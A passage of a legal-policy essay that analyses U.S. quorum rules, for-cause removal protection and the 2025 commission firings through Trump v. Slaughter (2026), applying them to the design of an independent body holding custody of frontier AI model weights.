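These calculations assume that the president has to wait for members to leave. A president who can fire them at will can open every seat in a day, whether the terms last five years or 14. Before the Slaughter decision, *Brief of Amici Curiae Professors Nicholas R. Bednar and Todd Phillips* warned the Supreme Court that ending removal protection would make fixed terms irrelevant. The warning seems to have been right about terms as a limit on the president. A fixed term at an agency like the FTC now mainly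 sets the longest time a member can serve without being reappointed.

Filling the seats still takes time. In an executive department, the president can usually name an acting official while the Senate considers a permanent one, but the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 excludes members of most commissions. The Constitution lets a president make temporary appointments while the Senate is in recess, but the Senate has prevented these since 2012 by avoiding breaks of ten days or more.

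The Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, shows how much the ban on acting members matters. If too few regular members remain, the bank's law provides for a temporary board made up mostly of officials who serve because of their other jobs. The bank lost its quorum on 20 January 2025, and acting appointments had it working again by 28 February. A similar rule for a custody body would give the president a friendly board in under six weeks, with no Senate vote. Without such a rule, a president who fires a commission's members and wants to use its powers has to wait for the Senate, unless the quorum rule lets the remaining members act alone.

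### Fixed and majority-in-office quorums

A quorum is the number of members who must take part for a commission to act. A fixed quorum stays the same however many seats are empty, so a commission that needs three members cannot act when it has only two. A majority-in-office quorum shrinks as members leave. On a five-member commission, it is three when every seat is filled, two after two departures, and one after four.

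Congress prefers fixed quorums when it writes a rule at all, but commissions that write their own more often choose the flexible kind. Bednar and Phillips sorted the rules as follows:

| Type of quorum | Set by Congress | Left to the commission |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 28 | 6 |
| Majority of members in office | 4 | 9 |
| "Majority", without saying of what | 8 | 6 |
| Mixed or unusual | 1 | 2 |
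| No rule found | 0 | 12 |

Lawyers disagree about how many members make a quorum when a statute doesn't specify. Kelliher describes the traditional common-law rule as a majority of the members in office. Bednar and Phillips, who reviewed the treatises and cases, conclude that it is a majority of all seats, including empty ones. They have the better evidence on the traditional rule, but Kelliher may be closer to how commissions work in practice, because federal appeals courts have often let agencies adopt looser rules. In 1996, for instance, one court upheld a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that when fewer than three members are in office, those members form a quorum. A statute creating a custody body should therefore state the number needed for a quorum and forbid the body to change it.

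Even a fixed quorum is not enough if the voting rule lets too few members decide. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission needs three members present, but a majority of those present decides, so two of its five members can act for the whole commission. The Federal Reserve Board needs five votes for certain decisions, but if fewer than five members are in office, a unanimous vote of those members is enough. That exception makes sense for a central bank in a crisis, but at a custody body it would let a president lower the number of votes needed for a release by emptying seats.

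### Commissions run by one member

Until 2025 the CPSC had five members, including three Democrats. The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, planned to fire staff at the agency's headquarters, and in May 2025 the Democrats voted to keep its representatives out. Trump fired all three that month without giving a reason. A judge reinstated them in June, but the Supreme Court let the firings go ahead on 23 July. The judge closed the case on 30 November 2026, after the reinstatement was overturned on appeal, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

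The commission has an unusual quorum rule, which Congress wrote after repeated vacancies. A quorum is normally three members. If only three members are in office, two are enough, and if only two are left, they can act as a quorum for six months. This allowed the two remaining Republicans to keep working after the firings. Then one resigned, leaving only the acting chairman, Peter Feldman.

One member is never a quorum under that rule, but the agency kept operating because Feldman held full decision-making power by delegation. Piper reports that the one-man commission issued safety standards and settled with companies that had knowingly hidden product defects. It also changed its cost-benefit method in a way that, by Piper's account, put a lower value on children's lives. Two new members took office on 19 August and 8 September 2026. On the second date, the CPSC announced in *U.S. Consumer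 Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) that it had a quorum again, about 16 months after the firings. That gap is a poor measure of how long the Senate can delay a president's appointments, since Trump had little need for new members while Feldman could act alone.

The CFTC ended up in the same position without anyone being fired. Four of its five members announced their departures between January and May 2025. The outgoing chairman chose not to stay as an ordinary member, two Democrats left, and a Republican went to run a cryptocurrency lobbying group. The agency's statute lets the remaining commissioners use all its powers despite a vacancy, and it has continued to operate with a single commissioner. On 1 December 2026, its current chairman, Michael Selig, was still the only member, although a Senate committee had approved two nominees, according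 to Marquez (2026), in *CFTC nominations advance to full Senate following committee approval*.

A third agency, the National Credit Union Administration, reached this result by interpreting the law that governs it. After Trump removed all but one of its board members, the agency announced in April 2025 that a single member counts as a quorum when there are no others, and said it had long held this view.

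The CPSC is the most worrying of the three for a custody body, because delegation got around a quorum rule that Congress wrote with vacancies in mind. The Supreme Court has limited such delegation somewhat. In 2007 the labor board expected to shrink to two members, one short of its quorum, so it delegated its powers to a group of three and let two of them continue after the third left. The Court rejected this arrangement in New Process Steel v. NLRB (2010). But it left in place earlier delegations to staff, such as the board's general counsel, and appeals courts have since let employees keep using delegated powers while a board has no quorum. The FTC's rules even pass some functions to its general counsel if no commissioners are left. A statute for a custody body would have to say that the power to release a model cannot be delegated to anyone, even before a vacancy occurs.

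### Boards that could not decide cases

Firings had the opposite effect at boards that needed a set number of members to act. Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the labor board, which needs three of its five members. He also dismissed Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which needs two of its three members and lost another, Limon, soon afterwards. Both boards lost and regained their quorums as the lawsuits over the firings proceeded. Bednar and Phillips date the loss of both quorums to 28 March 2025 and list both boards as still without one on 7 October.

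The merit board stopped deciding appeals just as the administration was dismissing thousands of federal workers. Its administrative judges could still issue first decisions, but if either side appealed, workers generally had to wait for the board to rule before going to court. The board had already lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, because of delayed nominations and confirmations, and had built up a backlog of 3,800 cases. In 2021 a federal appeals court refused to let employees bypass the board, calling the lack of a quorum a "temporary circumstance". But in 2025 another appeals court questioned whether the system still worked as Congress had intended.

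The labor board could not review its judges' decisions either, and federal law bars states from handling most of these disputes themselves. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, lost its quorum on 27 January 2025, when Trump removed two of its four members, but it was less badly affected. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, reports that the commission could still file lawsuits and continue investigations, but probably could not open major new ones or issue rules.

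A custody body that lost its quorum would leave its models locked, as a deadlocked one would. But a developer with a right to get its model back would have nobody to ask, like the federal workers, and the staff would keep guarding the weights with no members to supervise them. It might therefore be worth delegating some emergency powers to the staff, such as moving the weights away from a threatened site, but not the power to let anyone use the model.

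### When a president gains from a purge

Kelliher expects presidents of both parties to consider mass firings now that the Supreme Court allows them, and argues that the quorum rule will affect whom they fire. If a commission's quorum is a majority of the members in office, or its statute sets no quorum, an incoming president can dismiss every member from the other party. The commission can still act as long as one ally remains, and it then works like a department with a single head.

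A fixed quorum can discourage a president from firing every opponent on a commission. When the White House changes parties, the president's opponents often hold a majority of the seats, so firing all of them would shut the commission down. A president who needs it to issue rules or approve projects may keep just enough of them for a quorum. One who dislikes the commission's work can fire them all and accept, or even welcome, months of paralysis. Trump has at times taken the second approach. In his first term he refused to nominate members to a chemical safety board he had promised to abolish, and in 2025 he removed the leaders of the Institute of Peace and two foreign-aid foundations he planned to eliminate.

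Kelliher's account suggests that a fixed quorum would protect a custody body best against a president who wants a model released. That president needs enough members for a quorum and so has a reason to leave some opponents in place, though fear of dismissal might still sway their votes. A president who wanted to keep a model from a rival company, or from an agency that planned to use it, could fire enough members to leave the body without a quorum and stop any release. The weights would be safe from theft and misuse, but the president would have gained the power to block their release.

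A fixed quorum makes an incoming president's purge less attractive, but it also makes sabotage by a departing president more effective. In Kelliher's scenario, a president spends a term filling seats with allies and then, shortly before leaving, fires everyone from the incoming president's party. If this leaves three members on a five-seat commission with a fixed quorum of three, the new president has no ally to name as chair and can't fire even one opponent without stopping the commission. Replacing them would take months, or longer if the other party controlled the Senate. If the quorum were instead a majority of the members in office, the new president could fire all three and start again with one confirmed ally.

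An outgoing president could use this tactic at a custody body to deny a successor a model the country needed, or to leave hostile members in charge of it. Longer terms would not help, because the members the new president wanted to keep would already be gone.

Bednar and Phillips propose that when a firing would leave a commission without a quorum, courts should block it until the Senate has confirmed a replacement. They reason that the Constitution requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and that a president who disables the body responsible for a law violates that duty. Their rule would stop a president from firing too many members to leave a quorum, but it would not stop the departing president in the example above, who leaves exactly three members. Kelliher thinks a president could also use the same duty to ask a court to strike down a fixed quorum, arguing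 that it prevents the execution of the laws whenever firings leave seats empty.

That challenge looks weaker than the one that succeeded against removal protection. A fixed quorum does not prevent a president from removing anyone, and the Supreme Court enforced one against the labor board in 2010. This is partly why Phillips, writing in The Bulwark after Slaughter, recommends quorum rules that require members of both parties to be in office before a commission can act.

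## Removal only for cause, from 1935 to Seila Law

A fixed quorum gives a president a reason to keep some opponents on a commission, but those opponents still know that the president can fire them. A for-cause clause is meant to remove that threat. The usual grounds for removal are inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance or, in everyday terms, doing the job badly, failing to do it or abusing it. Some statutes word the grounds differently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

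### How the clause protects a vote

A president who wants to fire a protected commissioner has to give one of the reasons listed in the statute, and disliking the commissioner's votes is not enough. A fired commissioner can sue, and a judge decides whether the reason was real and lawful. In the Supreme Court's *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), a lawyer defending one of these clauses suggested reading it to let a president fire an official over general policy disagreements but not over a specific decision. The majority rejected this, partly because an official who must follow the president's policies or lose the job is not independent in any ordinary sense.

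Few firings reached a judge, so the for-cause clause mattered mainly because it let commissioners vote against the president without expecting to lose their jobs. In *Humphrey's Executor v. US* (1935), the Supreme Court reasoned that an official who serves at the pleasure of another person cannot be relied on to maintain "an attitude of independence against the latter's will". If a custody body had a for-cause clause, a president who wanted to remove the member with the deciding vote would have to find or invent misconduct, then defend the firing in court.

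### A postmaster and a trade commissioner

The Supreme Court first ruled in a major case on limits to the president's removal power in 1926. An 1876 law required the Senate's consent for firing certain postmasters as well as for appointing them. President Woodrow Wilson removed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for his lost salary, as Teaching American History's *Myers v. United States* recounts. The Court ruled against Myers by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that no president can execute the laws alone, so the president has to choose assistants and be able to dismiss any he can no longer answer for. Taft also relied on the First Congress, which set up the earliest departments in 1789 and, as he read the debates, accepted that the president could fire their heads.

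According to Teaching American History's summary, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in dissent that Congress had created the postmaster's job and could abolish it, so it could also decide who had the power to remove him. The 1876 law gave the Senate a veto over each firing. The Court did not decide in Myers whether Congress could instead limit the president's reasons for firing an official, although Taft's language was broad enough to cast doubt on such limits too.

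That question reached the Court nine years later. President Herbert Hoover gave William Humphrey a seven-year term on the FTC in 1931. Humphrey fiercely criticized his own agency, accusing it of spreading "Socialistic propaganda". In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign, explaining that their minds did not "go along together" on policy. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt fired him that October without citing any of the statute's grounds for removal. Humphrey insisted that he was still a commissioner until he died four months later. His executor sued for his salary from 8 October 1933 to 14 February 1934.

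Humphrey's side argued that the president could remove a commissioner only for the listed causes, and only after notice and a hearing. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the list was binding and constitutional. Justice George Sutherland distinguished Myers because it concerned a postmaster, who was a purely executive official. In his view, the FTC investigated and reported for Congress, recommended remedies to courts, and decided charges of unfair competition. He called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that it involved no part of the president's executive power.

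Humphrey's estate won money about 20 months after the firing. If Humphrey had lived, he would have been out of his seat all that time. A custody body would need a much faster remedy, because a president could use a delay like that to fill the vacancy and get a model released.

### Protection without a clause

In 1958 the Supreme Court extended the same protection to officials whose statute did not mention removal. President Dwight Eisenhower had fired Myron Wiener from the War Claims Commission, a three-member body that ruled on compensation claims from the Second World War. The justices unanimously inferred from the nature of this work that Congress had wanted the members to decide claims free of political pressure. Justice Felix Frankfurter compared the threat of removal to the sword of Damocles and held that Congress could protect the members from it.

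Several well-known commissions depended on a similar inference. Kelliher's article in the Yale Journal on Regulation lists seven whose statutes have no express removal provision:

- the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)
- the Federal Communications Commission (FCC)
- the Commodity Futures Trading Commission
- the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission
- the Federal Election Commission
- the International Trade Commission
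- the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress created the SEC and the FCC in 1934 without for-cause clauses. This was after Myers and before Humphrey's Executor, when such a clause might well have looked unconstitutional. Presidents and courts later treated members of both agencies as protected anyway. In a 2010 case about the SEC's powers over another board, both sides accepted that the president could fire SEC members only for cause, and the Supreme Court decided the case on that assumption.

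Kelliher thinks members of all seven commissions were removable at will from the start. His view fits the wording of the statutes better, though Wiener shows that the lack of a removal clause didn't settle the matter. In practice, the protection lasted only as long as presidents chose to respect it, and a president who broke with custom contradicted no statutory text. The founders of a custody body would be unwise to leave removal protection to custom.

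### The independent counsel and the accounting board

In Morrison v. Olson (1988), the Court considered an official whose work was plainly executive. Congress had provided for independent counsels to investigate crimes by senior officials, and the attorney general could fire a counsel only for good cause. Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department official under investigation, challenged the arrangement when he received a subpoena. The justices could not easily call criminal prosecution quasi-judicial, so they asked whether the limit on removal would "impede the President's ability to perform his constitutional duty". They decided it would not, because the counsel had a narrow task, made no policy and could still lose the job for misconduct.

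Morrison gave Congress a more generous test and kept the removal protection upheld in Humphrey's Executor, but it undermined Sutherland's reasoning in that case and no longer relied on it. In a footnote, the majority said that the FTC's powers, even as they stood in 1935, would now count as executive "at least to some degree". Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, wrote that his colleagues had swept the older case into the dustbin.

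The Court became less willing to uphold removal protections in Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (2010). The SEC could dismiss members of the accounting board only for cause, and the justices assumed that the president could dismiss members of the SEC only for cause. Five justices held that these two layers of protection were unconstitutional, because neither the president nor anyone fully under the president's control could decide whether a board member deserved to be fired. They struck down the board's protection and left the SEC's in place. A custody body would have the same two layers if only its protected members could fire its head of security, and then only for cause. That would be unlawful if the post were senior enough to count as an office under the Constitution.

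### The single director in Seila Law

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) began as a plan for a commission. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency modeled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the Obama administration also wanted a board. But when Congress created the bureau in 2010, it chose a single director with a five-year term and the usual for-cause removal clause. The director administered 19 consumer laws and could write binding rules, decide cases and seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Federal Reserve funded the bureau, so the director did not have to ask Congress for a budget each year.

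In 2017 the bureau demanded documents from Seila Law, a California firm that provided legal services to people in debt. The firm refused, arguing that the director's removal protection was unconstitutional, and two lower courts ordered it to comply. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, both the Trump administration and the bureau's director agreed with the firm on the constitutional question, so the justices appointed an outside lawyer, Paul Clement, to defend the law.

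In Seila Law, the Court held that the firm could challenge the director's removal protection even though nobody had tried to fire the director. The firm also didn't have to prove that a director without protection would have acted differently. Challengers to party limits had failed in the 1990s because they could not show that kind of difference, so a for-cause clause was much easier to attack. If a custody body had such a clause and gave orders to a developer, the developer could challenge the clause, perhaps with the White House's support.

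The firm won by five votes to four on 29 June 2020. Chief Justice John Roberts based his opinion on accountability. He reasoned that the whole country elects the president, who can answer for lower officials only if he can remove them. The CFPB's director was unelected and had no fellow commissioners to persuade, and the president could not freely dismiss him or her. The fixed term weakened accountability further, since a president elected in 2028 might never get to appoint a director. Roberts wrote that the Constitution divides power everywhere except in the presidency, where elections keep it in check, but the director held concentrated power without being elected.

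He also found little precedent for the arrangement. The bureau's defenders could name only four other agencies where one protected official had sole charge. One, the Comptroller of the Currency, had full protection for just a year during the Civil War, and the other three were recent and disputed.

The majority left two exceptions to the president's power to fire at will. One, its new reading of Humphrey's Executor, covered expert bodies with several members that "do not wield substantial executive power". The other, based mainly on Morrison, covered inferior officers (officials who work under a more senior appointee) who had limited duties and made no policy.

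Justice Elena Kagan, joined by three colleagues, thought the majority had made up both the rule and its exceptions. Under Morrison, she argued, Congress could limit firings as long as the president could still perform his constitutional duties, and a president who can dismiss a director for incompetence or lawbreaking can still perform them. She also thought the majority had misunderstood how control works in practice, because it is easier to get one person to do what you want "than a gaggle". A 1977 Senate report had called multiple membership "a buffer against Presidential control", and Congress often chose commissions for that reason.

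Kagan's observation that groups are harder for a president to control than individuals supports giving custody to a commission instead of a single official. But it was a risky argument to put to this Court, because if the constitutional problem is a lack of presidential control, commissions are a bigger problem than single directors.

### Why the ruling undermined commissions

On first reading, Seila Law was good news for commissions. Roberts contrasted the director with a balanced body whose members had staggered terms, and he suggested that Congress could repair the CFPB by turning it into a multimember agency. But he also compared the bureau's powers with those that the justices had attributed to the FTC in 1935:

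| | FTC as the Court described it in 1935 | CFPB in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Five members, no more than three from one party | One director |
| Terms | Seven years, staggered | Five years |
| Policy work | Reports and recommendations to Congress | Binding rules |
| Individual cases | Recommendations to courts | Final decisions |
| Lawsuits for penalties | Not considered | Yes |

By 2020 the FTC also wrote binding rules, decided cases and sued for penalties. It still had the leadership and terms that Roberts praised, but its powers resembled the CFPB's. Roberts dealt with this by limiting Humphrey's Executor to the powers the justices had considered in 1935, whatever the FTC was actually doing then. He added in a footnote that the 1935 conclusion that the FTC did not exercise executive power "has not withstood the test ...". In his account, agency rules and rulings are exercises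 of executive power even if they look like legislation or court judgments.

Kagan accepted that modern doctrine classifies agency work this way, but she thought it made no difference because Morrison had allowed protection even for a prosecutor. Once the majority had confined Morrison to inferior officers, her concession left little legal support for protecting commissioners from removal. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court had "repudiated almost every aspect" of Humphrey's Executor and that he would repudiate the rest in a future case. The Court did so in June 2026.

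Seila Law therefore protected commissions only if they did very little governing. The majority largely didn't answer Kagan's complaint that a group is harder to control than an individual, and its accountability argument applied about as well to five unelected commissioners as to one director. The majority left Humphrey's Executor in place because it saw no need to revisit it in a case about a single director.

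### The agency survives its protection

After finding the clause unconstitutional, the Supreme Court severed it, meaning that it struck out the clause and left the rest of the CFPB's statute in force. Seven justices agreed to do this, including the four who thought the clause was lawful. Roberts asked whether Congress would have preferred a bureau under the president's control to no bureau at all. Under the statute, if one part was struck down, the rest was to remain in force. Closing the bureau would also have left nobody to enforce its new ban on unfair financial practices, and the agencies that once did its other work could not absorb 1,500 employees and a $500 million operation. Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch would instead have refused to enforce the demand for documents.

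A consumer protection bureau under the president's control may well be better than none, but the same remedy could be disastrous at a custody body. A developer might hand over its model weights because the president could not fire the people guarding them. If a court later severed the protection, the body would keep the weights and the president would gain control over its members. Congress could try to prevent this with a clause that ends the body's power to release models if its members lose their protection. Since judges ask what Congress would have wanted, an explicit instruction should influence them strongly. Congress would still have to decide where the weights go. Returning them to the developer would remove the check on the developer, and destroying them might waste a valuable system.

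A year later, Collins v. Yellen (2021) applied Seila Law to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Shareholders wanted to undo an agreement that sent nearly all of the companies' profits to the Treasury. The agency's single director had less power over private business than the CFPB's, and the statute allowed removal "for cause" without listing any causes. The Court still struck down the clause, refusing to rank agencies by importance and holding that even a modest limit on firing a single director was unconstitutional. President Joe Biden replaced the director the same day.

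The shareholders did not get the agreement cancelled. The Court reasoned that the agency's leaders had taken office lawfully, so the invalid clause did not automatically void their decisions. To recover anything, the shareholders would have to show that the clause itself had harmed them, for example by stopping a president from firing a director he wanted gone. Similarly, a developer suing a custody body might defeat the members' removal protection but fail to recover its weights, and the president could then fire everyone who had been guarding them.

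### One elected president, or offices at a distance

The unitary executive theory prevailed in these cases. It starts from Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in a single president. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which overruled Humphrey's Executor, gives the historical argument at length. In the 1780s most states had weak governors who could act only with a council's consent. Delegates to the Constitutional Convention knew this model and rejected it. Alexander Hamilton argued that when several people share executive power, they blame one another and the public cannot tell whom to punish. In 1789 the House deleted wording that appeared to grant the president the power to fire the secretary of foreign affairs and substituted a clause that assumed he already had it.

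Supporters also doubt that independence takes politics out of an agency. An agency cut off from the president may listen more to the members of Congress who oversee it. Kagan made a version of this point as a professor in 2001, and the Slaughter majority quoted it. The accountability argument is serious for custody of AI. If a board refused to release a model that could have stopped a cyberattack on hospitals, voters could not remove its members, and the president could truthfully blame the board.

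Defenders of for-cause clauses reply that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the Convention never discussed it. The Constitution does let Congress make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's powers, including laws that create offices and define their duties. The president must see that the laws are faithfully executed, but Kagan reads this as requiring faithfulness to the law, not to every policy the president prefers. A for-cause clause lets the president enforce that duty.

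Support for limits on presidential removal also goes back to the ratification debate, when Hamilton wrote that the Senate would have to consent to removals. James Madison, who led the case for presidential removal in 1789, still saw reasons why the official who settled the Treasury's accounts should not serve at the president's pleasure. When Congress created the Second Bank of the United States in 1816, it let the president appoint and remove only five of the 25 directors. Congress began adding for-cause clauses in 1887, and by one count the heads of 48 agencies eventually had this protection. Elected lawmakers passed these statutes and presidents signed many of them, so independence was itself a democratic choice. It also had a practical purpose, which Kagan illustrated with a president who wants lower interest rates before an election. A president who wanted to use a frontier model in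 the same campaign would be an even stronger reason to keep some decisions out of the president's direct control.

The record from 1789 seems too divided to settle whether Congress can restrict the president's power to remove officials. Members of the First Congress held at least three views, and a law that left the president free to fire one secretary did not necessarily mean that Congress could never limit that power. On policy, the case for insulating officials from the president is strongest where a president's short-term interests conflict with the public's, as they might over a powerful AI model.

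But even Kagan accepted that Congress could not protect the president's close military or diplomatic advisers from removal, because the Constitution gives the president his own duties in war and foreign affairs. A body that kept a model from the armed forces during a conflict might interfere with those duties, so its members could have lost their protection when they would need it most, even under the dissenters' test.

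## The 2025 firings and Trump v. Slaughter

Seila Law left the for-cause clauses at the FTC and similar commissions in force, and presidents largely followed them until Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. About a week into his second term, he fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democrat on the National Labor Relations Board (Kruzel, 2026, *US Supreme Court will not review Trump’s firing of labor board member*). Federal law barred him from dismissing labor board members without cause, and Wilcox had started a second five-year term in 2023. Around the same time, he removed two members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. He then removed Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board and Ellen Weintraub of the Federal Election Commission.

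In February Trump also increased his control over the remaining commissioners. For decades the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had reviewed departments' proposals with large economic effects. Executive Order 14215 extended that review to many independent agencies, so the White House could object to a commission's major proposals regardless of who sat on the commission.

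The Supreme Court's account of the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) suggests that Trump hardly needed to fire anyone to control the agency. The FTC began 2025 with three Democrats and two Republicans. On his first day, Trump named a new chair, Andrew Ferguson. The old chair, Lina Khan, followed custom and resigned a few weeks later, which left two members from each party. Trump's nominee for the empty seat was awaiting a Senate vote in March when Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya.

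Trump told the two commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that Article II gave him the authority to remove them. He did not accuse either of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously. One more confirmation would have broken the commission's tie anyway, so the main effect of the firings was to leave no commissioner who was likely to dissent.

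Through the spring and summer, Trump went on to dismiss three Democrats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), all but one member of the National Credit Union Administration's board, and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He also tried to remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook.

### How many members Trump fired

By early 2026, Piper counted 20 members with for-cause protection whom Trump had fired or tried to fire. They served on 12 of the 17 full-time bodies that have such protection. Piper also counted 16 Democrats whom Trump had fired or tried to fire from 11 party-balanced bodies. Adding the two totals would probably count some people twice.

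The Congressional Research Service wrote on 2 July 2026 that Trump had dismissed "dozens" of protected officials and that members of at least eight agencies had sued. Its figure may be higher than Piper's because Piper left out part-time boards. Both counts were made before the last three members of the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, left in July 2026. Some of those three may have resigned, so they can't simply be added to the number of firings.

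The range of agencies affected is probably more informative than the exact total. Trump tested removal protections at about 70% of the full-time bodies that had them, including some that decide individual disputes and have little to do with a president's agenda. A body with custody of frontier AI could not have counted on the technical nature of its work to help it escape notice.

### Interim orders that let the firings stand

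Fired members who sued did well at first, because trial judges had to follow Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 decision that upheld the FTC's for-cause clause. Judge Beryl Howell ruled for Wilcox in March 2025. The government asked for a stay, which would have suspended the ruling during the appeal. The full federal appeals court in Washington refused, noting that the Supreme Court had repeatedly described Humphrey's Executor as good law.

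The Supreme Court granted the stay on 22 May, saying the government was likely to show that the labor board exercises "considerable executive power". The Court was predicting how the case would end, and it did so on its emergency docket, where the justices handle urgent requests without the usual full hearing. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the majority was using that docket to revise existing law.

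In July the justices did the same for the CPSC, in a case brought by Mary Boyle and the other two fired Democrats. Slaughter's case should have been harder for the government, since William Humphrey had also served on the FTC. On 2 September an appeals panel refused a stay, holding that the government had no likelihood of success against a precedent so directly on point. The Supreme Court granted a stay later that month. It also took up the case before the appeals court had decided it, and asked the parties to argue whether to overrule Humphrey's Executor.

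| Who sued | Body | Fired | Supreme Court let the firing stand meanwhile | Time between | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcox | National Labor Relations Board | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months | Lost on appeal in December 2025; the Supreme Court declined to hear her in October 2026 |
| Boyle and two colleagues | CPSC | May 2025 | July 2025 | About 2½ months | An appeals court overturned their reinstatement; the judge closed the case in November 2026 |
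| Slaughter | FTC | March 2025 | September 2025 | About 6 months | Lost in the Supreme Court in June 2026 |

For-cause protection therefore stopped working in practice more than a year before the Court struck it down. Slaughter was out of her job even though the statute protecting her, and the precedent upholding it, stood until 29 June 2026. Litigation delayed the final loss of a seat by about six months at most, and members were in office for only part of that time.

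The delay also led some fired members to stop contesting their removals. Bedoya resigned while the case was pending, so the trial judge dismissed his claims. Piper reports that several other fired members gave up their lawsuits, which made some of the changes effectively permanent whatever the Supreme Court decided. Wilcox's case lasted about 21 months, more than a third of a five-year term.

The government also argued that even if the Court upheld removal protection, judges could not reinstate a fired commissioner. Justice Sonia Sotomayor rejected this argument in her Slaughter dissent because courts have long had ways to settle who holds a public office and have ordered the reinstatement of executive officials before. The majority did not need to resolve the point because it found the firing lawful. If the government were right, removal protection could be nearly worthless to a custody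 body, since an illegally fired member might receive back pay but would never regain the vote that would have kept a model locked.

### The argument from Article II and 1789

The justices ruled 6–3 for Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion and, as in Seila Law, started with Article II and the accountability of a single president. He argued that officials who carry out the laws use the president's power, not their own, and that if the president could not dismiss them, they could use it against the president's wishes.

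Roberts then turned to the First Congress's debates of 1789. Some members thought the Senate had to agree to each removal, and others thought Congress could decide who had the removal power. James Madison argued that the Constitution had already given it to the president and that Congress had "no right to diminish or modify" it. Roberts concluded that Madison's side won and that later opponents of presidential power accepted the result. Andrew Jackson fired hundreds of officials, many for partisan reasons. Senator Daniel Webster thought this was a bad system, but in 1835 he still called the president's authority a settled point.

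The main disagreement is over what Congress settled. Sotomayor read the debate as deciding only that a president may remove officials when the law doesn't address the matter. The House never considered whether a statute could limit the president's reasons for removing them. Roberts thought the two questions were the same. He reasoned that if the removal power comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict pardons or vetoes.

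Roberts's argument depends mostly on that step, which is weaker than he made it sound. Congress regulates many things that the Constitution assigns to the president, including which offices exist and what their holders do. But Madison's words support Roberts, and Sotomayor has no equally clear statement from the winning side that Congress could restrict the president's reasons for removing an officer.

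Each side finds some support in later history. After the Civil War, Congress passed the Tenure of Office Act, which required the Senate's consent for most firings. Presidents resisted the law until its repeal in 1887, which Roberts took as proof that they never accepted limits. But also in 1887, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads and let the president remove its members only for cause. Sotomayor counted 140 years of similar laws from that point, to which presidents hardly ever objected.

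### Three powers the Court called executive

Once Roberts had established his general rule, the FTC was an easy case for him. The agency administers about 80 statutes, and he identified three powers that made its members the president's subordinates:

| Power | What the FTC can do with it | Why the majority called it executive |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Decide what papers a company must file before buying another, or how a website must check that a parent has consented | Filling in a statute's details for private parties carries out the law, even if the result looks like legislation |
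| In-house enforcement | Order a business to comply, with financial penalties, before the dispute reaches a court | Deciding cases against private parties applies the law to them |
| Lawsuits | Sue for penalties and refunds, as in a case that ended in a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025 | Choosing whom to sue, and for what, is part of the president's duty to execute the laws |

Roberts called each of these executive in its own right, which suggests that an agency with only one of them would also lose its protection. Under his broad general test, an agency that carries out a congressional mandate against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". Forcing a developer to hand over a model would almost certainly meet that description, though guarding one that a developer had handed over voluntarily might not.

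The reference to "quasis" mocked Humphrey's Executor, which had called the FTC's work quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial. Roberts kept one proposition from that decision, that an agency with no executive power need not answer to the president. He wrote that "if anything more is left" of the decision, the Court overruled it.

### Why the precedent did not save the clause

The Supreme Court does not normally overrule a decision just because a later majority disagrees with it. Roberts weighed four considerations and found that all of them counted against Humphrey's Executor. He thought it was poorly reasoned because it renamed investigating and prosecuting to avoid calling them executive. It was also inconsistent with later cases, and the Court had applied it only once, to the War Claims Commission in 1958.

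Roberts also thought the precedent was hard to apply. Lower courts and lawyers couldn't agree whether it protected every commission with several members, only those with a party balance, only those with a little executive power, or only those closely resembling the FTC of 1935. Sotomayor answered that judges had applied it for decades without much trouble. She blamed the recent confusion on the Court's own emergency orders, which had let firings go ahead without explaining what remained of the precedent. Her explanation fits the timing, since several of the rulings Roberts cited date from 2025.

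The justices disagreed most sharply over reliance, meaning what people had built on the assumption that the 1935 ruling would stand. Sotomayor pointed out that within weeks of that ruling, the House rewrote the bill creating the labor board to give its members the same protection from removal. Congress later created dozens of agencies on that basis. Roberts replied that Congress had no legitimate interest in keeping power that belonged to the president.

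This reply is a weak reason for abandoning precedent. It assumes that the old decision was wrong, but respect for precedent matters mainly when a court thinks so. Nine decades of precedent, dozens of statutes and the acceptance of more than a dozen presidents did not make this promise safe, which is discouraging for anyone deciding whether to trust a custody body. A developer would have to allow for the possibility that a court might undo a new body's protections too.

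### What the Court left undecided

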